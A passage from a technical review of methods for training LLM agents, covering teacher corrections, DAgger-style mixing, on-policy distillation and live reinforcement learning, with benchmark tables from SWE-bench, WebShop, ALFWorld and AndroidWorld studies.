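To create corrected runs, Lauffer and colleagues had the teacher take over from the student at a turn drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 30, a range that includes the steepest rise. At the switch, software rewrote the history in the teacher's tool format. The researchers did not tell the teacher that another model had written the earlier steps, and they discarded any run in which the student submitted its work before the switch.

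In one example, the student had to find out why yamllint, a program that checks configuration files, did not apply a list of excluded files. The student spent 29 turns reading the same few source files in blocks of 50 lines, then started again from the top. After Claude took over, it read the rest of one file and noticed that the code accepted a single string but not a list. It reproduced the error, changed the code and ran the project's tests, which passed.

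The researchers masked the student's turns as well as the environment's text, so that the student would learn from Claude's part of this run and not from the 29 wasted turns. They kept only runs that passed all the tests, then removed repetitive ones, meaning those with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. These rules removed 3.6% of the runs for the 32-billion-parameter student. Taken literally, the file-reading rule would exclude the yamllint run, so the filter may have worked somewhat differently in practice.

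The results on SWE-bench Verified, starting from the same student each time, were:

| Further training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 cloned runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected and 961 cloned runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected and 2,000 cloned runs | 40.0% |
| Corrected runs without masking | 31.8% |
| Corrected runs without the repetition filter | 36.4% |

The fairest comparisons use nearly equal amounts of data. The student trained on 1,922 runs, half of them corrected, solved 23 more of the 500 tasks than one trained on 2,000 cloned runs (4.6 percentage points). With 2,961 and 3,000 runs, the difference was 4.0 points. Both differences are within the margin of error for separate samples of 500 tasks, though a paired comparison would narrow that margin. The 40.0% score should also be compared with scores from the same set-up. SWE-smith-LM-32B, an open model trained purely by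 cloning, has a published score of 40.2% but reached 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it.

Masking had a larger effect than the choice between corrected and cloned runs. Without masking, the student gained only 0.6 points instead of 8.8. Training on runs that the student had completed alone also made the 32-billion-parameter model much worse, even though every run had passed the tests. Some tasks are easy enough to solve despite long detours, so keeping only successful runs does not remove bad habits. In Lan and colleagues' experiments on WebShop and ScienceWorld, by contrast, adding the student's own successful runs helped.

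A smaller experiment used a 7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter open model as teacher. The student's score on SWE-bench Lite, another selection of GitHub issues, rose from 13.3% to 17%. Masking made no difference here, but without the repetition filter, training lowered the score to 11%. The filter removed 8.5% of these runs, perhaps because both models were prone to loops.

Later handovers may produce better students. Lauffer and colleagues built three training sets of equal size, with handovers at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30, and the resulting students scored 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%, a difference of at most eight tasks. They also could not show that corrections stopped the student from getting stuck. By GPT-5's classification, loops accounted for 50.0% of the failed runs without a submission for the student trained on 3,000 cloned runs, and 53.7% for the best corrected student.

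### Mixing turns instead of switching once

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* stays closer to the original algorithm. Its students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and its teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model. The students were trained on 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software issues with tests.

In each of five rounds, the teacher and student attempted 512 tasks together, with one of them chosen at random to act at each turn. The teacher supplied a label at every turn. The researchers removed runs that did not end with a valid patch, but they did not require the patch to pass the tests. They trained the student on each new batch before collecting the next.

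The teacher's share of turns fell from 100% to 80% and then to 60%, where it stayed for the last three rounds. If each turn is assigned independently, a student that acts on 40% of turns controls three given consecutive turns only 6.4% of the time. The student therefore had little chance to get as lost as the one in the yamllint example, and it never trained acting alone, as it must in live use.

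The students were tested on the 466 tasks of SWE-bench Verified that ran in the researchers' set-up, out of 500:

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

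The methods ranked in the same order at both model sizes, which is some evidence that the ranking is not due to chance. At 8 billion parameters, DAgger scored 3.6 points (about 17 tasks) higher than on-policy distillation and 6.4 points higher than fine-tuning.

Some of the baselines were weak. GRPO trained on only 293 tasks, so its poor result is weak evidence about live reinforcement learning in general. The fine-tuning baseline had 684 runs, because the teacher's other attempts failed the tests, whereas DAgger filtered runs less strictly and could use up to 2,560. A separate comparison for the 4-billion-parameter student matched the amount of training data between fine-tuning and DAgger. On 100 of the test tasks, fine-tuning peaked at 20% and ended at 19%, while DAgger reached 26%.

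The KL measurements also support this. With fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter student's divergence from the teacher rose again late in training. With either kind of shared control, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. But the handover method matched DAgger on this measure and still had a success rate 2.8 points lower, so lower average divergence cannot be the whole explanation.

Much of the gain from every kind of teacher data came from the model learning to submit a patch at all. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model submitted one on 52.1% of tasks, the fine-tuned model on 97.6%, and the DAgger-trained model on 97.9%. Since the last two rates are almost the same, DAgger's advantage over fine-tuning must come from better patches.

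### Students that never reach useful situations

A weak student may end up in situations where the teacher can offer little useful advice. For example, a shopping agent that cannot yet write a search query never reaches a product page, so it gets no advice about choosing a size. In *Revisiting DAgger*, this problem made on-policy distillation slow to start. After about 3,000 training samples, the distilled student solved 13% of the 100 test tasks, compared with 20% for each method with shared control.

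In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the teacher's perplexity on the student's words, which is high when the teacher assigns them low probability. Perplexity rose from turn to turn during a run, and another 100 training steps barely reduced it. They conclude that the teacher is least reliable where the student most needs help.

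*ATOD* (2026) reports what looks like the opposite pattern, with a larger gap between teacher and student in early turns than in late ones. But perplexity depends only on the teacher's probabilities, while the gap compares them with the student's. If both models' predictions become less certain late in a run, perplexity rises while the gap shrinks, so a small gap does not prove that the teacher's guidance is good.

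Li and colleagues' remedy, Guided-OPD, starts with the teacher taking every turn and reduces the teacher's share to zero over the first 80% of training. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's turns and is scored on its own turns. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher, a 0.6-billion-parameter student's average success rate across ALFWorld (a household simulator), ScienceWorld and WebShop rose from 11.3% under ordinary distillation to 15.0% under Guided-OPD. The average rose from 16.1% to 19.9% for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and from 21.1% to 25.4% for a 4-billion-parameter student.

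Withdrawing the teacher was essential. When the teacher took a fixed 25%, 50% or 75% of turns, the 1.7-billion-parameter student succeeded on 16.1%, 15.6% and 14.8% of tasks, no better than with ordinary distillation. The student's average partial-credit score did rise with the teacher's share, so it seems to have learned intermediate steps without learning to finish tasks alone. These results suggest that a floor lower than the 60% used in *Revisiting DAgger* might have worked better there, although the tasks and training losses were different.

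A fixed schedule also ignores what the student is doing at the moment. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation*, let the teacher inspect each response before the environment acts on it. With *r* for the teacher's probability of a token divided by the student's, the disagreement on that token is

$$g = r - 1 - \log r$$

which is zero when the two agree. If *s* is the average of *g* over the response, the teacher replaces the response with probability $s/(1+s)$. Suppose a four-token response has three tokens on which the models agree and one that the teacher finds 100 times less likely than the student does. Then *s* is 0.90, and the teacher steps in 47% of the time. If the same token follows 99 uncontroversial words of reasoning, the chance is only 3.5%. Averaging could thus let a fatal click through when a long and sensible explanation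 precedes it.

With this method, a 1.7-billion-parameter student nevertheless scored 27.5% on ScienceWorld, compared with 17.1% for ordinary distillation and 26.1% for its 4-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher's share of the text fell automatically as the student improved. Liu and colleagues' method also outperformed others that used the same number of interventions, so the timing of help seems to matter as well as the amount.

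The ranking of these methods is less settled than the tables suggest. In Liu and colleagues' test, Guided-OPD scored 16.2% on ScienceWorld with the 1.7-billion-parameter student, slightly below ordinary distillation. Li and colleagues found a clear gain for a student of that size, but they used a larger teacher.

Evidence from a different kind of work comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Cov*. Their agent writes test programs for computer chip designs, and a simulator reports how much of the design each program exercises. A 4-billion-parameter student learned in three stages:

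1. It imitated a 30-billion-parameter teacher's drafts and repairs. Its pass rate on 83 unfamiliar designs rose from 28.4% to 60.2%.
2. It wrote drafts itself. The researchers picked mainly the worst ones, had the teacher repair them and kept the repairs that helped most. The pass rate rose to 67.0%.
3. It repaired its own drafts, with the same selection, and reached 69.2%. The teacher's pass rate was 63.9%.

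While the student was weak, it learned more when the teacher repaired the student's drafts than when the teacher repaired its own, given equal numbers of examples and simulator calls. Once the student had nearly caught up, its own repairs were about as useful as the teacher's. Training on the data from each new stage in turn also worked better than pooling all the data, which is what DAgger's fourth step does. That result may be specific to this task, in which the agent is given only its latest draft and the simulator's report, with no long history of mistakes.

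### Teachers with hidden information

A teacher that can do a task may still not know how to rescue a student halfway through. Choudhury and Sodhi (2025), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, make the teacher's job easier by giving it information that the student will never see. In ALFWorld, this includes the locations of objects. In WebShop, it includes the attributes and options of the right product. Their method, LEAP, proceeds as follows:

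1. The student learns a first policy by cloning.
2. It attempts training tasks alone.
3. For failed runs, the teacher reads the student's reasoning and actions together with the hidden information, and writes better versions of both.
4. The student trains on all the corrections so far, and the cycle repeats.
5. The researchers keep the version that does best on validation tasks.

With GPT-4o as teacher, Llama-3-8B's success rate on 134 unfamiliar ALFWorld games rose from 65.7% after cloning to 91.0% after one round. It fell to 83.6% after the second round and rose to 91.8% after the third. GPT-4o without the hidden information had a success rate of 65.7%. On WebShop, the student's average score rose from 29.4 to 61.8 out of 100, slightly above GPT-4o's 58.4.

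The hidden information can also ruin the teacher's advice. In one game, the agent has to find two kettles and put them in a cabinet. A teacher that uses its knowledge freely tells the student to "head straight to stoveburner 4" because the kettle is there. Nothing in the student's history shows where the kettle is, so the student can learn only to guess confidently, as in the earlier shoe-size example. A better correction says that kettles are often on stoves and worktops, which the student can apply in another kitchen. Even then, the teacher reveals some of the hidden information if it chooses the fourth burner when nothing visible distinguishes it from the first.

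Choudhury and Sodhi wrote five versions of the teacher's prompt, ranging from one that used the hidden information least to one that used it freely. After one round, the student of the most cautious teacher succeeded in 73.1% of games and the student of the middle one in 91.0%. The student of the most revealing teacher succeeded in 5.2%, far below its starting point.

Their theory describes the same trade-off. With *J* for total reward over *T* steps, at least one of the trained students satisfies

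$$\frac{J(\pi)}{T} \ge \frac{J(\pi^E)}{T} - H(\varepsilon + \gamma)$$

where $\pi^E$ is the informed teacher and *H* measures how costly a single mistake can be for it. The quantity ε is the gap between the teacher's behaviour and the best imitation possible without the hidden information, and γ shrinks with more rounds of training. More information raises the teacher's reward but also tends to raise ε.

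An agent does not always need a separate, stronger teacher. When Llama-3-8B received the hidden information and corrected itself, its ALFWorld success rate rose to 82.1% and then 91.8%, matching the result with GPT-4o. On WebShop, self-correction helped, but the student did not reach GPT-4o's level. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a token-level version of this idea, called on-policy self-distillation, in which the student scores its own text after seeing a reference solution or feedback.

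Choudhury and Sodhi say the student beats its teacher, GPT-4o, on ALFWorld partly because it has learned where the simulator tends to put objects, while GPT-4o looks where they usually are in real homes. That knowledge could mislead the student in a simulator that places objects differently, so beating GPT-4o on ALFWorld does not make it a better searcher in general.

### The price of live corrections

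Corrections require a live environment where the student can safely make mistakes, such as a resettable copy of the shop or repository. Developers who chose to train on logs often lacked such an environment.

The main expense of corrections may come from having to collect them again for each student, rather than from the number of teacher answers. If every run took 40 turns, the five rounds in *Revisiting DAgger* would need about 102,000 teacher actions. The fine-tuning baseline would need about 94,000, because the teacher attempted all 2,338 tasks and most of its runs failed the tests. But a developer can reuse cloned runs for any number of students, whereas corrections fit the mistakes of one student at one stage of training. Lauffer and colleagues note that their corrected runs become outdated as the student trains on them, and suggest collecting them in several rounds.

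Hard tasks take even more attempts per success. In Lauffer and colleagues' first set of tasks, 62.3% of the shared runs succeeded, so each success took about 1.6 attempts. In a harder set, only 12% succeeded, so each success took about eight. In on-policy distillation, the teacher doesn't have to write anything and can score a finished response in one pass, but the student's runs still take time. In chip design, the simulator can be the bottleneck. Zhang and colleagues say a single test takes seconds in academic work and minutes or hours in industry.

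### New repositories, familiar work

Both software studies tested their students on repositories that were not used for the practice tasks, but the students still had to fix an issue in an existing code base. Lauffer and colleagues used only the SWE-agent scaffold, and *Revisiting DAgger* used only OpenHands, so neither study tested whether a student corrected in one scaffold recovers equally well in another. In Thangarajah and colleagues' comparison, models often lost much of their score when moved to a different scaffold.

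Their gains are therefore evidence that the procedure can remedy covariate shift when the environment changes modestly. The same procedure could prepare a student for a new shop by running in a safe copy of that shop, where the student could make its own mistakes with the delivery form. The teacher would also have to know how to use the new shop, or be able to work it out.

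## Continuing with reinforcement learning in a live environment

Live reinforcement learning requires only a way to score the result, whereas teacher corrections require a teacher that knows how to do the task. The agent can therefore find solutions that no teacher has shown it. Developers usually start with imitation and then switch to reinforcement learning. The review *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this order typically gives the best results when a reliable reward is available. DigiRL, a phone agent from 2024, was an early example. It started from AndroidInTheWild, a collection of 715,000 recorded phone runs, and then continued training online (Hu, Liu and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, 2026). WebRL, from the same year as DigiRL, trained web agents on a curriculum of tasks that evolved during live training.

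### Why each stage needs the other

GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, so some of them have to go better than others. If an attempt earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a group of eight contains both outcomes is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

| Success rate | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 0% | 8% |
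| 5% | 66% | 0% | 34% |
| 20% | 17% | 0% | 83% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 90% | 0% | 43% | 57% |

At a 1% success rate, the agent makes about 104 attempts for each group it can learn from. Hu and colleagues put a single step in a graphical interface at 0.5 to 2 seconds. With 20 steps per attempt and one second per step, those attempts would take 35 minutes on one device. Training on demonstrations can raise the success rate above this level without any live attempts.

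*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that only some tasks need supervised training before reinforcement learning. Its model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, started with a success rate near zero on both WebShop and ScienceWorld. On WebShop, 20 updates of reinforcement learning raised the rate to 34.4%. The reward included a small penalty for invalid actions, which may have helped because failed attempts could then earn different scores. On ScienceWorld, even extensive reinforcement learning left the rate near zero. Supervised training that included expert demonstrations raised it to 18.0%, and reinforcement learning then added 20.2 percentage points.

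Imitation, in turn, needs live training, which rewards the completed purchase and gives the student practice in the situations it actually reaches.

### How long to imitate

*How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on web agents. It compared 1,370 training configurations, switching from imitation to GRPO at different checkpoints, and found better outcomes when the switch came early, though not immediately. This is consistent with Caccia and colleagues' finding that an agent they trained on WorkArena stopped writing out its reasoning when imitation went on too long.

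In the theoretical model from *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), reinforcement learning earns almost no reward at first, and imitation gets the model past this plateau. Errors in the demonstrations reduce this benefit. Imitation alone therefore beats reinforcement learning alone when the computing budget is small, but does worse when it is large.

The checkpoint with the highest success rate is not always the best one to continue from. Suppose a late checkpoint solves 30% of the practice tasks every time and never solves the rest, while an earlier one has a 20% chance on every task. The late checkpoint scores higher, but none of its groups contains both a success and a failure, so GRPO cannot improve it. With eight attempts per group, the earlier checkpoint produces a mixed group 83% of the time. Developers can compare checkpoints by running each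 one eight times per task on a sample of practice tasks and counting the mixed groups.

### Keeping logged data in the mix

Developers can also keep the demonstrations in use during live training, by adding the cloning loss to the reinforcement learning loss:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_{\text{clone}}$$

The second term gives the agent something to learn from when all eight attempts fail, and helps it retain old skills. But it also keeps pulling the agent towards the teacher's choices after the agent has found better ones.

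Studies of such mixtures compare them with different alternatives, so their results conflict less than they seem to. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* cites several studies in which a combined loss did better than either loss alone. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared two mixed methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT, with imitation followed by reinforcement learning. The sequence scored higher on mathematics benchmarks close to the training data and matched the mixed methods on others. A version of the sequence with 50 reinforcement learning updates used 55% of LUFFY's computation and 41% of ReLIFT's. Mathematics problems have no environment, so it is uncertain whether the same ranking holds for agents.

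Another option is to store the agent's own successes. Hu and colleagues describe how UI-TARS, a family of agents for phones and computers, draws on a buffer of earlier successful runs when every attempt in the current batch has failed. If one stored success is grouped with seven new failures, its GRPO advantage is +2.65 and each failure's is −0.38. But the stored run comes from an older version of the policy, so it is not strictly on-policy data.

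### How tightly to hold the policy

The KL penalty that holds the agent near its starting policy also limits how much it can improve. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from that policy, measured over complete attempts, in an environment that always responds in the same way. The best policy then gives each attempt a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{R/\beta}$, where *R* is its reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, the odds of success therefore grow by a fixed factor:

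$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With β = 0.5, an agent that starts at 1% can reach at most 6.9%, while one that starts at 20% can reach 65%. With β = 0.2, the first agent can reach 60%. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so these numbers do not apply to it exactly, but they show why an agent trained with a strong penalty needs a good starting point.

Developers can loosen the limit by updating the reference policy. If the agent that reached 6.9% becomes the new reference, the same penalty allows it to reach 36%. The *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Venus Team at the Chinese technology company Ant Group, describes a gradual version. The KL penalty protects basic skills such as clicking and swiping. The reference moves part of the way towards the current policy whenever that policy beats it by a set margin on validation tasks.

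A fixed reference does not guarantee stable training. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics and found that when they never updated the reference, the model's answers could suddenly become much shorter and its reward on validation problems fell at the same time.

### Signs of trouble during training

Entropy measures how much a policy varies its choices:

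$$H = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

An agent that picks each of four links equally often has an entropy of 1.39. If it picks one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the entropy is 0.17, and in 78% of groups it picks that link in all eight attempts. If that link is wrong, the agent will seldom find out that another was better.

Lanchantin and colleagues saw entropy fall sharply in mathematics training while average answer length stayed stable, so a developer who monitored only length would have missed the fall. They tried rewarding higher entropy but had trouble keeping entropy steady. Entropy fell less in training on open-ended requests, where a model scored the answers on a continuous scale. UI-Venus-1.5 also includes a bonus for entropy. The bonus starts large, because offline training tends to leave policies too deterministic to explore,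 and shrinks as live training continues.

Success can also fall at the start of live training, when the first updates may depend on a handful of mixed groups. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of tasks after imitation, 22% after ten live updates and 45% after a hundred. A developer who tests only the final checkpoint would miss the drop, and one who stops after ten updates would conclude that live training does not work. Practice scores are a poor guide because agents usually act with more randomness in practice than in tests. Liu and colleagues, for example, used a sampling temperature of 1.0 for practice and 0.4 for validation. Running the imitation checkpoint and the early live checkpoints on the same tasks with the same settings gives a safer comparison.

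### Ordering the tasks

In the study introduced earlier, Xi and colleagues divided the tasks in five environments into easy and hard ones, according to how often the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded. They then used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 models on different selections and orders. The average scores across the five environments were:

| Training tasks | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
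|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 73.5 | 75.5 |
| Hard only | 74.5 | 78.9 |
| All, mixed | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| Easy, then hard | 77.4 | 79.1 |
| Hard, then easy | 75.7 | 76.9 |

Xi and colleagues recommend starting with easy tasks, but the advantage over mixing difficulties is only 1.0 point for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger one. Going from hard tasks to easy ones is worse at both sizes. Skills also carried over well between difficulty levels. When the 7-billion-parameter model practised only easy WebShop tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. These models already succeeded fairly often before training. Order probably matters more for an agent that almost always fails at the hard tasks, since its groups of attempts would contain no successes.

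The Venus Team mixed easy, medium and hard tasks in every training batch for UI-Venus-1.5, grading difficulty by the expected number of steps (up to 10, 11 to 20, and more than 20).

### Limiting harm from exploration

A penalty for wrong purchases can teach the shopping agent to avoid them, but only after it has made some, so the environment has to prevent the harm. Hu and colleagues recommend live reinforcement learning for resettable benchmarks, self-hosted websites and phone tasks with minor consequences. For irreversible or high-risk work, they favour offline training and rule-based checks before any live use. A copy of the shop with a dummy payment system would let the agent click "Buy" any number of times. On the real shop, the scaffold could block the final click and score the contents of the basket instead, though the agent would then get no practice with the steps that follow.

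The reward can also encourage careless behaviour. In UI-Venus-1.5, a successful attempt with *T* steps earns

$$R = R_{\text{comp}} \cdot \eta^{(T - T_{\min})/T_{\min}}$$

minus a penalty for any action that the software cannot parse. Here $R_{\text{comp}}$ is the reward for completing the task, $T_{\min}$ is the length of the shortest successful attempt in the group, and η is at most 1. If η is 0.8 and the shortest success takes six steps, a success with 12 steps earns 80% of the full reward. This discourages going in circles, but it also favours an agent that guesses the right shoe size over one that opens the size guide to check.

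### What live training added in UI-Venus-1.5

UI-Venus-1.5 is a family of agents that operate phones and websites from screenshots. The Venus Team built it from Alibaba's open Qwen3-VL models in four stages:

1. Training on 10 billion tokens of interface data from more than 30 datasets, supplemented by over 30,000 verified runs on real devices.
2. Offline reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the recorded action at each step.
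3. Live reinforcement learning on complete tasks, using GRPO. Rules checked the outcome where possible, and a model judged the rest from the final screenshot.
4. Merging the separate models for phones, websites and locating screen elements into one.

Offline reinforcement learning had a clear limit. The share of correct steps kept rising, but the share of complete tasks peaked and then fell, on both phones and websites. The Venus Team added the live stage for this reason. After each stage, the success rates on AndroidWorld were:

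| Stage | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on interface data | 39.0% | 57.0% | 67.1% |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 45.3% | 63.5% | 68.0% |
| Live reinforcement learning | 59.8% | 72.7% | 75.5% |
| Merging | 55.6% | 73.7% | 77.6% |

Live training added 14.5, 9.2 and 7.5 percentage points at the three sizes, more than offline reinforcement learning added at each. The smallest gain is about nine of the 116 tasks, so the gains at all three sizes together are more convincing than any one of them. The live stage also introduced new tasks and used far more computation, so the gains can't be attributed to acting live alone.

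These results are also weak evidence about unfamiliar apps, because the training procedure did not clearly exclude AndroidWorld's apps from live practice. On VenusBench-Mobile, a harder phone benchmark that the team considers closer to everyday use, the largest model completed only 21.5% of the tasks.

### How fresh the attempts must be

Live attempts are slow, so it would help if the model could learn from attempts by a slightly older version of itself. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this on mathematics and instruction following, not on agents. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, using pairs of better and worse answers that the model had generated. They varied *s*, the number of updates before they switched to the latest version of the model to generate answers. Offline training used answers from the original model throughout, and fully online training switched to the latest version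 after every update. "Semi-online" here means anything in between, whereas in UI-S1 it meant replaying recorded screens with the model's own history.

| Training | *s* | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 33.9% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7% | 36.4% | 39.4% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 61.1% |
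| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 58.5% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 59.1% |

The first two tests contain mathematics problems. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge (here GPT-4o) preferred the model's answer to a baseline answer, adjusted for length. Semi-online and online training gave similar results, and both clearly beat offline training. But refreshing the training answers only every 100 updates made training on instruction following too unstable.

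Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that semi-online training would suit agents, which could keep learning while long attempts finish. This is plausible, but an outdated version of an agent also reaches situations that the current version no longer would. If the shopping agent has stopped opening the page for rain boots, last week's attempts would still teach it how to leave that page. The tolerable delay could therefore be shorter for agents than for mathematics.

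### Training in one environment and testing in another

Xi and colleagues studied transfer by training in one of five environments and testing in all of them. Two of them were WebShop and ALFWorld. In SearchQA, the agent answers questions with a search engine. In TextCraft, it crafts items in a text game based on Minecraft, and in BabyAI it moves through a grid of rooms. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores were:

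| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.23 |

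On average, training added 41.5 points in the practice environment and 3.4 elsewhere, so about 8% of the gain carried over. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 50.7 and 3.3 points. Lv and colleagues' GRPO agent kept 98% of its gain with new tools, but each of those tools had a counterpart among the old ones. Real changes of website probably fall between these two cases.

Transfer was better when the two environments needed the same skill. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pasted the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details. Transfer also depended on the target environment. Training elsewhere raised BabyAI scores by an average of 10.6 points, left SearchQA scores unchanged, and lowered ALFWorld scores by 1.4 points. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens"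 after every invalid action, which gives a model new to the environment little help.

Agents also made different kinds of errors in unfamiliar environments. GPT-5-mini sorted the errors into eight types. Contradictions and memory lapses, such as repeating a completed step, made up 4.3% of WebShop errors for agents trained on WebShop and 21.9% for agents trained in other environments.

The harm from training on BabyAI comes mainly from WebShop, where the score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Without that result, the average change would be +1.8. The cause of the fall is still uncertain. Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list of valid actions that BabyAI provides at every step, but the 3-billion-parameter model practised with the same list and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. A small student project at Stanford trained a 3-billion-parameter model on BabyAI with and without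 the list and found no difference in transfer to ALFWorld. However, the success rate there was only about 1% in every condition, including before training, so the project could hardly have detected a difference.

### Training in several environments

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. The second round of training caused fairly little forgetting, lowering scores in the first environment by an average of 2.0 points. The largest drop was on TextCraft, from 80.9 to 71.6 after training on SearchQA.

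Training in one environment first did not usually improve scores in the second. Xi and colleagues describe these scores as matching or exceeding those from training in the second environment alone, but in their detailed results, the score was higher in only five of the 20 pairs and 2.3 points lower on average. The largest shortfall was on BabyAI, where the score was 75.6 after training on ALFWorld and 88.8 without it.

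The harmful effects of training in a single environment also persisted. A model trained on TextCraft scored 38.3 on WebShop, but 23.0 after further training on BabyAI. The order of training affected scores in environments the model had not trained in. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score of 40.6, compared with 25.0 for the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it a better place to start.

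Finally, they trained the model in all five environments, either one after another or with the tasks mixed at random. The results were comparable, though long sequences caused more forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA. One model can therefore learn several environments. But they didn't hold out any environment, so the results don't show whether training on a variety of them prepares a model for a new one.

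Order made a much larger difference in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. Training on mathematics first and open-ended requests second gave a Math500 score of 33.3%, below the untrained model's 47.4%. The reverse order gave 54.7%, and mixing the two gave 57.3%. Mixing is therefore the safer choice when a developer has access to all the environments at once.

### Which environments and settings help

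Liu and colleagues found a less encouraging pattern. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four environments, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a grid. After the supervised training described above, the success rates were:

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
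| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| ScienceWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

All 12 scores in unfamiliar environments fell in this study, while most rose in Xi and colleagues' study. For example, training on ALFWorld lowered the WebShop score here but raised it in theirs. The studies used different models, and only this one began with supervised training, so transfer seems to depend on the starting model as well as the environments.

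Liu and colleagues linked smaller losses to practice environments with more information in each observation and harder planning. They measured information in characters and planning difficulty by the average number of steps per attempt, counting each failure as the maximum of 50. Sokoban and ScienceWorld scored high on both measures. ALFWorld's observations were about half as long as the others, and WebShop's tasks took the fewest steps. Realism did not explain the ranking, since training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, did less damage than training on ALFWorld, a simulated household. But four environments are too few to establish this pattern, and the planning scores for ALFWorld (42.0) and Sokoban (44.0) differ little. Longer training on Sokoban also lowered ScienceWorld success to 9.7%, a lower rate than after training on any other environment.

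The researchers tested the first property directly by adding irrelevant text to the observations in about half of the practice attempts. In ALFWorld, the text might mention that a wall is blue or describe a monitor that shows a shopping page. Across both starting models, 11 of 15 scores in unfamiliar environments were higher than without the added text, three were lower and one was unchanged, with an average gain of 2.8 points. Scores in the practice environment fell only slightly. But only one of the 15 scores ended up above its level before reinforcement learning, so the irrelevant text mostly reduced the drop that reinforcement learning caused.

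The choice of demonstrations also affected what the model forgot. The supervised stage covered ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld but not Sokoban. Training on Sokoban lowered WebShop success from 34.4% to 15.0% in the model without this stage, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% in the model with it. The effect on Sokoban was the opposite. Training on WebShop left Sokoban success almost unchanged without the supervised stage (12.5% before and 12.8% after) but lowered it from 14.1% to 9.0% with it. A log from many shops may protect the agent's skills in those shops but make it more likely to lose other skills.

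Written reasoning mattered most outside the practice environment. One model trained on ALFWorld did slightly better there when it trained and acted without reasoning (77% against 73%). But when the model with the supervised stage trained on ALFWorld without reasoning, it succeeded on only 1.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 30.5% with reasoning. A developer who tests only in the practice environment could therefore conclude that reasoning is unnecessary. A few other comparisons showed the opposite effect. The models trained without reasoning were also tested without it, so the experiment does not show how much of the loss came from training.

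## Practising with self-generated transitions and learned simulators

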